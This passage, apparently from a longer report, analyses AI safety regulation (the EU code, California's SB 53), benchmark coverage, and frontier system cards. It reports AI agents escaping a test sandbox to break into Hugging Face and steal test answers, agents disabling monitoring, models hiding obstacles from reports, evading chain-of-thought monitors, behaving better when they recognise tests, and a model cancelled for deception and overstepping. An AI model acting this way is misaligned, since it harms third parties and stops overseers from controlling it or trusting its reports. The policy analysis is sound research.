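More than a year before the first of these incidents, some safety researchers worried that efforts to make chatbots inoffensive would give their own work a bad name. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF and then founded the Alignment Research Center, made this argument in *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (December 2022), shortly after ChatGPT appeared. He defined alignment as the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designer wants. He cared about it mainly because he put the risk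 of an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction, at around 10–20%.

On this definition, alignment lets developers decide whether a chatbot writes sexual stories or discusses politics. What they should decide is a separate question, and developers can answer it differently. Christiano feared that if companies presented very cautious chatbots as the great success of alignment, people who found those chatbots irritating would turn against alignment. That could weaken efforts to stop developers from releasing systems that might kill everyone. One commenter on his post already complained that "alignment" had come to mean forcing AI to express the correct politics. Christiano replied that honesty and helpfulness were each still a bigger part of the alignment work on ChatGPT.

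The backlash over Gemini later provided some evidence for Christiano's fear. President Trump's July 2025 executive order against "woke AI" cited a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including Vikings. But the backlash was not against research on catastrophic risks, and one of the order's two principles is truthfulness, which Christiano also wanted to train into models.

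Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, accepted the point about backlash but objected to treating the two kinds of work as separate. His *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term* argued that work on today's problems produces technical tools and laws that people can adapt when the stakes are higher. He gave the example of laws on the misuse of image generators, which could establish definitions of harm and hinder risky releases. He also thought safety researchers made more enemies by dismissing present-day harms than companies did by releasing prudish chatbots.

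The nudification ban is the kind of law Casper had in mind, and parts of it could be useful elsewhere. A legislator could ask whether serious help with a cyberattack is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of using a model, and whether the safeguards are adequate. Christiano was more sceptical, agreeing with much of Casper's reply but expecting rules for catastrophic risks to look extremely different from rules on discrimination or autonomous weapons. The ban's wording supports him to some extent, since it relies on providers correcting misuse after somebody reports it, which would be far too late after a biological attack.

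Alexander gave a more direct reason to connect the two. OpenAI had used the best alignment methods it knew to stop ChatGPT from being offensive, and users got around them within days. He argued that, whether or not one cares about offensive chatbots, this showed a leading company could not control its own system. The sycophancy incident strengthens his argument because the failure came from the rewards used in training. A team that learns to detect when a model is optimizing for approval is working on a problem that will matter in much more capable systems.

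Progress in reducing offensive output is less reassuring about deliberate misuse. *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* argues that methods such as RLHF have largely stopped chatbots from producing toxic text for unsuspecting users, but defences against catastrophic risks must come from elsewhere. These methods can protect users who aren't trying to provoke an insult, but a criminal will keep rewording a request to get around them.

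Companies that use the same training methods may also run different tests. When a commenter asked how to judge whether GPT-4 might kill everyone, Christiano said he would first test whether it could take over if it tried. If it could, he would look at whether its training might lead it to try, and measure whether it ever switched abruptly to new ways of cheating for reward. Tests for offensive language don't show whether a chatbot could take over or whether it might try.

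## Laws that require catastrophic-risk assessment: the EU and California

Paul Christiano expected rules on catastrophic risks to look very different from rules on what chatbots say, and the ones the EU and California now have do look different. They require developers to write their own safety policies and follow them, whereas New York City prescribes a calculation and China prescribes a pass rate. The EU and California rules apply to developers of the most capable models, so an airline that only rents a model normally has no duties under them.

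### The EU code, step by step

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) offers developers a way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic committed to signing in July 2025, while Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

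A signatory first writes a framework, which is its policy for assessing and reducing risks. It then takes each model through these steps:

1. Identify the risks. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.
2. Write scenarios in which each risk leads to harm.
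3. Test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. Compare the result with limits that the framework sets, leaving a safety margin.
5. If a risk is unacceptable, add safeguards or hold the model back, then assess it again.
6. Send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market.
7. Monitor the model in use and report serious incidents.

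The compulsory list reverses the priorities of the laws in New York City and China. Every signatory must examine weapons and loss of control, while discrimination, privacy and sexual images appear only as examples of further risks to consider. Those further risks count as systemic only if they arise from the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely.

The rules require testers to have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only variant. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the company's scenarios, and must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. They must explore the model without a fixed script, to find behaviour that nobody predicted. The European Commission suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which would be hard to fit into the last two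 weeks before a launch.

Signatories must usually bring in independent evaluators too. They may go without if they search early and find nobody qualified, or if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. To qualify for the second exception, the new model must score no higher than the old one on benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. Small increases can therefore add up over several updates. If a developer made ten updates, each scoring one percentage point higher on a biology test than the version before, and used each version as the reference for the next, the score would rise by ten points without any outside evaluator seeing the model. However, the AI Office would receive the developer's reports and could object.

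Signatories also choose their own limits. For the four compulsory risks, these must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be above the model's current capabilities. A lenient limit could meet these conditions, but the signatory has to justify it to the AI Office. If the risks exceed the limit, the signatory may not continue developing, releasing or using the model until it has made them acceptable.

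The report to the AI Office must include all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks and explain why the developer went ahead. It must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples help the reader understand a test but can't confirm its result. For example, if an agent cheats in 5% of runs, five random samples will contain no cheating about 77% of the time.

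Signatories must submit a first report on a serious incident within two days if the model disrupted critical infrastructure, five if it was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, ten if somebody died, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The public sees much less, because signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

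### What California requires

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers "frontier developers", defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. This threshold is ten times the EU's and includes operations used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish basic facts about the model, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

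California defines catastrophic risk more narrowly than the EU defines systemic risk. A single incident must put more than 50 people at risk of death or serious injury, or more than $1 billion of property at risk of damage or loss. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. Manipulation is not on the list. An agent that stole $2 million from each of 1,000 companies in unrelated incidents could fall outside the definition, despite causing $2 billion in losses.

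A large frontier developer must:

- publish a framework and follow it, covering subjects such as capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, and risks from using its models internally;
- review the framework every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days;
- publish, with each new frontier model, a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators;
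- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The developer can publish the assessment summaries in a system card. If the developer breaks these rules, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just big enough to be classed as large under the law.

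| | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks always in scope | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, loss of control |
| When a developer must hold a model back | When it judges the risks unacceptable | When its own framework requires it |
| Outside evaluators | Compulsory, with exceptions | Developer must disclose how far it used them |
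| Who sees the test results | The AI Office in full, the public in summary where necessary | The public in summary |

SB 53 requires developers to describe how they approach thresholds and assessments, but it does not require any particular test or set a minimum standard for either. Developers can be fined for breaking their own promises, which gives their lawyers a reason to promise less. A company that promises to test every model for cyberattack abilities can be fined for skipping one. If it promises to test "as appropriate", the attorney general would find it much harder to prove a violation.

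The whistleblower rules partly counteract this. Staff who assess catastrophic risks can report a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. A manager who quietly skips a promised test therefore risks being reported by the staff who would have run it.

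### How much the laws changed testing

The leading developers were already doing some of this risk assessment before the laws required it. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major companies had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, but found their reporting inconsistent. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the code's safety and security measures with existing industry practice. If a company was already testing its models for biological-weapons risks before the code existed, its testing is not evidence that the code works.

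In the December 2025 assessment of twelve companies' frameworks by Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic scored highest, at 34%. A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would have scored 75% and the median company scored 20%.

The EU code covers several of the areas where companies scored lowest. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, but the code requires open-ended testing. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The code requires measurable limits. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. One step a signatory can take to meet the code's duty to assign responsibilities is to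 have an executive who monitors risk and does not also run research or products.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without a clear explanation. Both the EU code and SB 53 now require companies to explain changes. Several frameworks measured risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. California's rules don't prevent this, because a developer can write such a comparison into its framework and then comply with that framework.

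Repeating the assessment would help show what the EU code has changed. If signatories improved on unknown risks and measurable limits while Meta, a non-signatory, did not, the code would be a likely cause, especially since SB 53 can apply to all of them. But the scores measure written commitments, so a company that has started to test more would still get a lower score if its lawyers had made its promises vaguer because of SB 53.

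The existing evidence is mostly about documents, such as Microsoft's revised framework and the fuller frameworks that five American developers published. It is also early. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission could not demand information, obtain access to models or order recalls until 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

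I expect the largest effect at companies that had not tested for loss of control at all, because the code requires signatories to assess that risk.

### What public benchmarks cover

The best-known public benchmarks are of little help to a developer that wants to test for the four compulsory risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined six of them, with 194,955 questions in total. Five appeared in the public documents of leading developers, and the sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, is a newer set of questions by experts. The researchers used a language model to label each question with the abilities and tendencies that the EU code lists as sources of risk, after finding that its labels agreed well with those of human experts on 597 questions. They then assigned the labels to the four risks.

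| Risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the most relevant ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber abilities |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 on evading human oversight |

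The 0.4% figure overstates how many questions test for loss of control. Of the 844 questions in that category, 813 are labelled "misalignment", and most of those test whether a model knows the ethical theories in philosophy exams. A model could know those theories thoroughly and still lie to its developer. Without the 813 questions, 31 remain, or about one in 6,300 of the total.

The 88% for manipulation is even more misleading. Most of it comes from factual questions, where Prandi and colleagues treat a wrong answer as a hallucination, and from questions about social bias. A model that names the wrong capital of Australia has not manipulated anyone. The totals may also count some questions more than once, because they add up labels and one question can have several.

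The choice of benchmarks also affects the results. BBQ, a test of social bias, supplies 30% of the questions, though Prandi and colleagues found it in the documents of only two of the five developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The same two companies used SecureBio, a biology benchmark, but the researchers left it out of the final six benchmarks. Including it would have raised the figure for weapons, but probably not by much, because there are nearly 200,000 questions in total.

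Prandi and colleagues write that the dominance of hallucination, bias and reliability "crowds out the evaluation of other critical risk factors". Their data show an imbalance, but not that testing for some risks displaces testing for others. More than half of the questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions that a computer can mark, so dropping it would not free a biologist to test for weapons. Question counts are also a poor measure of effort, because a simulated office in which an agent might try to switch off its monitoring could take weeks to build and still count as one test.

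Developers have good reasons to keep their more dangerous tests private. Detailed questions about making a virus could help an attacker, and published questions end up in training data, so a high score may only show that the model has memorised the answers. Loss of control is hard to test with a quiz because testers need to give an agent tools, a task and an opportunity to misbehave.

Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies commission confidential evaluations from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, but object that outsiders can't rely on these tests because they aren't part of a standard public system of accountability. That was a fair criticism in 2025. Under the EU code, the AI Office now receives the results and samples of private tests, although the public still depends on summaries. Gray Swan's tracker shows that public testing has also become more relevant to catastrophic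 risks.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation of their cyberattack abilities got out of a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the legal complaint that Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test.

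OpenAI's test was the kind that a harm framing calls for, and it harmed somebody outside the company. It also revealed misalignment, since nobody had asked the agents to steal answers. A law that requires more dangerous-capability evaluations but not secure places to run them could therefore increase the danger. The EU code does include isolated environments among its security measures, mainly to stop a model from copying itself out of the company.

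California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November after the Hugging Face hack. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes the state's view that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security practices. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The complaint about fairness has some force, but if every lab knew that agents might misbehave in tests, OpenAI had more reason to contain them.

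The two legal grounds that Xinhua describes are public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Both are much older than SB 53, which does not clearly cover the break-in. Two of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, with its threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, but excludes evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. The exclusion might not apply, because an evaluation of hacking skills is arguably not designed to elicit deception of the developer, but the state would still have to prove the deception and the increased risk.

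Bonta also cited OpenAI's early-October report that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. If they did so deceptively during ordinary work, that might fit the fourth definition better than the break-in does.

The financial penalties depend heavily on how the court counts violations. The law allows $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. According to the complaint, OpenAI privately acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. If the court counted 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation each, the total would be $265,000; if it counted a million misled users, the total would be $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which could matter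 more than the penalties.

If the complaint is right about the 80 incidents, the public learned of at most a third of them. The suit gives other developers a reason to publish such incidents, because concealing them could lead to a similar claim that they misled the public.

### Whether lawsuits encourage testing

Bonta's complaint draws on problems that OpenAI itself found and reported, which could make other developers warier of looking for problems in their own systems. As a hypothetical example of when this would happen, suppose an agent has a hidden flaw with a 10% chance of causing an incident, and losing the resulting lawsuit would cost the developer $100 million. The state wins 40% of the time if the developer never tested for the flaw, and 90% if the developer knew about it.

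| | Chance of an incident | State's chance of winning | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never tests | 10% | 40% | $4 million |
| Tests and halves the risk | 5% | 90% | $4.5 million |
| Never tests, and courts treat this as harshly as knowing | 10% | 90% | $9 million |

A lawyer concerned only with liability would advise against the test in the first case, even if it were free and halved the chance of an incident. If courts punished ignorance as harshly as knowledge, the same lawyer would recommend the test. A legal duty to test has a similar effect, because a developer can no longer claim ignorance as a defense.

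Protecting honest reports also helps. The European Commission's code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests and does not punish false statements made reasonably and in good faith. Neither rule would stop the attorney general from using a published research paper in court. But publishing more weakens the part of California's case that concerns undisclosed incidents, so the suit gives developers some reason to publish as well as to stay silent.

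### The exemption for research

Other attorneys general have also demanded answers from OpenAI. Their coalition describes the experimental model as "released" in July, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI says it was being evaluated. In Europe, the difference between release and evaluation could determine whether the law applies.

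The AI Act does not cover research, testing or development of a model before it reaches the market. A developer could argue that this exempts an experimental model in an internal evaluation, even if the evaluation goes badly. On this reading, the code's five-day deadline for reporting a cyberattack would be only a voluntary promise for such a model.

One reply is that signatories to the code have agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development and internal use. Another is that the Act's exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers are part of the real world. The second reply is weaker than it sounds, because legislators were presumably thinking of planned trials, such as a pilot with real customers, and not of an escape.

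Regulators have a better argument based on the exemption's purpose. It gives researchers freedom to study dangerous behaviour in a closed laboratory, where mistakes affect only the company. That reason no longer holds once agents reach another company's systems. A broad exemption would also leave a developer's riskiest models with the least supervision, since the newest models spend their first months in internal testing. SB 53 avoids part of this problem by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

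### Third-party audits

All these rules rely heavily on what developers report about themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors verify developers' claims with access to confidential information, much as accountants verify a company's finances. The auditors would examine the whole organisation as well as its models, including internal use, security and how it makes decisions about safety. The break-in supports this broad scope, because an audit of only the finished model would have missed the weak security around the test.

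Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies mostly on information from the company. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors see more confidential material and take less on trust. The top two levels are not yet feasible, but at the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

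In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62% and 87% of experts, depending on the risk, agreed that outside audits before deployment would effectively reduce it, and 98% thought such audits were technically feasible. These are expectations, since nobody had yet measured what such audits achieve.

Power's argument about defensive auditors is a reason for caution about audits of AI companies, because their auditors would have the same worry about lawsuits. A developer could also use a clean audit to show that its statements were reasonable and in good faith under SB 53, much as the employers in Edelman's research used their personnel procedures. Whether the audit protects the public depends on how thorough it was.

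The obvious weakness of these audits is that developers pay for them. An auditor whose next contract depends on the developer has a reason to be lenient, and a developer that can choose among auditors has a reason to look for a lenient one. If five auditors each had an independent 20% chance of passing an unsafe company, that company could consult all five, publish only the best result, and get a pass 67% of the time. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard terms that prevent such shopping, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Some of them work for organisations that could gain from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, but these proposals would constrain those organisations too.

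Audits could also compete with testing for qualified staff. The EU code suggests that evaluators have a relevant PhD, have developed a recognised evaluation method, or have about three years' experience in the field. Few people can judge both a language model and a laboratory protocol. If every large developer needs some of these experts on staff and others to check the work, they may spend their time repeating established tests instead of developing better ones for loss of control. In the multitask model, g would then be positive even between two kinds of catastrophic-risk work. The code reduces this pressure by encouraging developers to share evaluation methods and not requiring them to repeat assessments that are still valid. Training more evaluators would reduce it further, but will take longer than writing the next framework.

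## What frontier developers test, and a release stopped by the results

An auditor of a frontier developer would probably start with its system cards. Anthropic published one for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI published one for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Less than two months earlier, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in tests for misalignment.

### What the latest cards cover

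OpenAI and Anthropic both run all four kinds of test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also covers GPT-6.2 Sol, and Anthropic's card also covers Claude Mythos 5.2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses both cards in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Kind of test | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Biology, cyberattacks, autonomy, influence campaigns |
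| Misalignment | Deception about work, gaming of oversight, evasion of monitors | An updated assessment of alignment risk |
| Security | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection |
| Content and fairness | A chapter on "model safety and behavior" | A chapter on "safeguards and harmlessness" |

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. GPT-6.2 Astra reached Critical for cyberattacks and High for biology and chemistry. It is also the first model OpenAI has released that reaches High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI rates a model Critical for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

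*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, a biology test that OpenAI calls exploratory. For the test, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. OpenAI wants to know whether a model could help researchers decide which hypotheses to test. The test would be a poor basis for stopping a release, because somebody who guessed at random on 21 yes-or-no questions would get at least 14 right about 9% of the time.

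A test by outsiders did change the model. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). One of its benchmarks consists of requests for help evading biosecurity screening. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. Versions with all the production safeguards had refused throughout, so the filters would have protected the public release anyway, but anyone who got past them would have reached a model that rarely refused. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, 15 weekdays after it got access. That is less than the 20 business days in the EU code, although OpenAI's own staff may have had longer.

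OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of attacks in OpenAI's automated tests of prompt injection hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attacks were independent, an agent that met 100 of them would fall for at least one about 98% of the time with the older model and 19% of the time with the newer one. An airline could reasonably welcome that improvement and still limit the refunds its chatbot can issue.

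OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra for misalignment by simulating more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks. The model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI calls this "blocker deception". The imaginary permit software has the same fault, since it cannot open a fire-safety certificate and doesn't mention it.

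Anthropic's content tests gave mixed results for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that it gave harmless answers to single requests slightly less often than Claude Opus 5, mainly when users asked about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better than Claude Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. It was also slightly more even-handed on political prompts, a subject US federal agencies can now ask vendors about.

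### Whether one kind of test displaced another

The table gives a rough count of the tests in the GPT-6 Astra card, based on the card's contents list. Each lowest-level heading that reports a test counts as one, except that three headings on parts of one monitoring study count as one together. The content category includes tests on health and false information. The misalignment category includes tests of whether a monitor can spot misbehaviour in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

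| Kind of test | Headings | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Content and fairness | 7 | 9 |
| Security | 3 | 4 |
| Misalignment | 17 | 51 |

OpenAI lists a separate chapter on dangerous capabilities, starting on page 71. The GPT-6.2 card covers them first, under seven headings, with 16 pages on biology alone.

Misalignment accounts for 80% of the pages counted in the table, but page counts, like question counts, are a poor measure of effort. A company can report an established content test in one small table, but it needs more space to explain a new test of deception and defend its method.

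A better sign of crowding out would be a category that shrank as another grew. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October for GPT-6.1 Terra, keeps all seven content headings from the previous card and adds one on mental health. In the eight weeks between the two cards, alignment tests became important enough to stop a release. Anthropic's cards for Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November both have chapters on catastrophic-risk policy, cyberattacks, harmlessness and agents. At this level of detail, neither company dropped a category. But a few weeks is too short to reveal a slow decline, and a heading can remain after the team behind it has shrunk.

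Developers also drop tests for reasons unrelated to competition for staff. OpenAI retired two older prompt-injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores. It had earlier added a harder set of content tests, built from difficult real conversations, because the old ones no longer separated good models from better ones. The two retirements reflected progress, so counting them as losses would overstate crowding out.

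Some of the work serves several purposes. OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to look for prompt injections and write jailbreaks. The jailbreaks cover violence, biology and cyberattacks, so work on one attacker improves the tests of safeguards against both everyday and catastrophic misuse. In the multitask model, g is probably negative for these tests. This doesn't show that GPT-Red helps measure whether a model hides its mistakes when nobody is attacking it.

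### Which results can stop a release

A bad result in a dangerous-capability evaluation usually leads to more safeguards. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, and the company released it after strengthening its protections against harmful use. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, and released it with the expanded biology safeguards it already used for Fable. These tests can stop a release only if the company decides that its safeguards are inadequate, so a developer could test thoroughly for years without holding back a model.

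Content and security failures tend to lead to repairs. When GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol turned out to be easier to jailbreak than before, OpenAI launched them after adjusting which high-risk requests they refuse. SecureBio's finding led to a repair within about a week. Mowshowitz notes that the jailbreak problem was only partly fixed.

Misalignment is harder to fix late in development. A filter can block questions about pathogens, but no simple filter catches an agent that claims to have finished a job it skipped. OpenAI monitors its agents for misbehaviour, which it says takes significant computing power, but it regards the model's own alignment as the main protection. Since the Hugging Face break-in, it has run "blocking" alignment evaluations, which a model must pass before staff can use it, followed by a period of restricted use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also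 places alignment tests at internal deployment, before public release. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

A test that can stop a release also has to work on a model that may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Suppose a model misreports its work in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and never misreports in those. Testers would measure a rate of 2%. If the next model misreported just as often in real tasks but recognised 90% of tests, the measured rate would fall to 1%, and the company could announce an improvement. Mowshowitz suspects something like this is happening and treats scores that merely hold steady as a sign that things are getting worse. This is an inference, since nobody knows how much awareness changed the scores. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card,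 OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says the new model was supposed to be much better at doing tasks without human help. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day.

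*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports two reasons for the decision from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception, and it was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Both are forms of misalignment, and both matter more in a model that people want to let work on a task unsupervised.

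After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch. It later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra weeks before its planned release, which is much better evidence that the tests matter than any written policy. The cancellation was a smaller sacrifice than it might have been, because customers already had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. Fifty days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

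Jain's reported explanation includes no scores or threshold, so outsiders can't tell how bad the results had to be to stop a release. GPT-6.2 Astra passed although it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles, so OpenAI evidently accepts some deception. But GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of the 20 models in Gray Swan's later test. The cancelled model, GPT-6.1 Astra, may have been far worse, or OpenAI may have become more lenient after losing one release. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the cancelled model's scores with those of the two released models.

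### Legal exposure, reputation or harm

After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI had strong legal reasons for caution. If it had released a model it knew deceived people and overstepped its instructions, and that model had damaged a customer's systems, OpenAI would have had difficulty arguing that the damage was unforeseeable. Seven weeks later, California raised foreseeability in its lawsuit over the break-in.

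It is less clear that any law required the cancellation. Under both SB 53 and the EU code, whether a developer must cancel a release depends largely on its own policy or judgement. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices meet these rules, and said its Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond them. Jain did not say which kind of practice stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

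Concern for reputation could also explain the decision. Users of an agent that lies about its work will eventually catch it, as users of GPT-4o noticed the flattery, and many of them pay. Product quality is another possible reason, because a business has little use for an assistant whose reports it must check line by line. But the cancellation also brought some bad publicity, including headlines that the model "lied, cheated, and accessed apps without permission". OpenAI confirmed the story only after a newspaper reported it, whereas a company that cancelled a model mainly to win credit for caution would probably have announced the decision itself.

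Jain's statement that development should be safe inside the company as well as after release fits a concern about harm. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards. That also fits a concern about harm, because hardly any customer would have noticed if the run had gone ahead. But the pause came a month after an unreleased model had reached outside systems, so a lawyer would have recommended it too.

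All three framings supported the decision to stop the release, so cases where they disagree are more informative. OpenAI's monitoring results may be one such case, because customers notice when a model lies about their work, but few would notice that its chain of thought had become harder to monitor. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading them in some tests. OpenAI released both Astra models, whereas the fault more visible to customers stopped a release. A brand-risk framing would predict this difference.

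OpenAI's choice has a reasonable defence. The evasion appeared mostly when testers had told the model to evade, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra apparently deceived people without being told to. Someone who cared only about harm could rank the deception as the worse problem. OpenAI also disclosed the decline in monitorability prominently in both cards, which would be odd if it was protecting its image.

Internal documents could better show which explanation is right. If OpenAI had written down a limit for deception before it tested GPT-6.1 Astra, the decision would look less like a reaction to events. Knowing whether staff kept using the model after the cancellation would also help. A company worried about customers' reactions could allow internal use, while one worried about harm would restrict it. However, SB 53's rules on internal use also give a compliance department a reason to restrict it.

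### Bias, labour and environmental effects

At frontier developers, tests for catastrophic risks may be crowding out tests for everyday ones, because new laws reward testing for weapons and loss of control and cover bias much less. People usually worry about the reverse. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on testing for everyday risks.

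They examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 sources from after release. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from outsiders, 17 entirely from developers, and 20 contained developers' results for both their own and other companies' models. The researchers scored what each source reported on seven subjects:

- bias and stereotypes;
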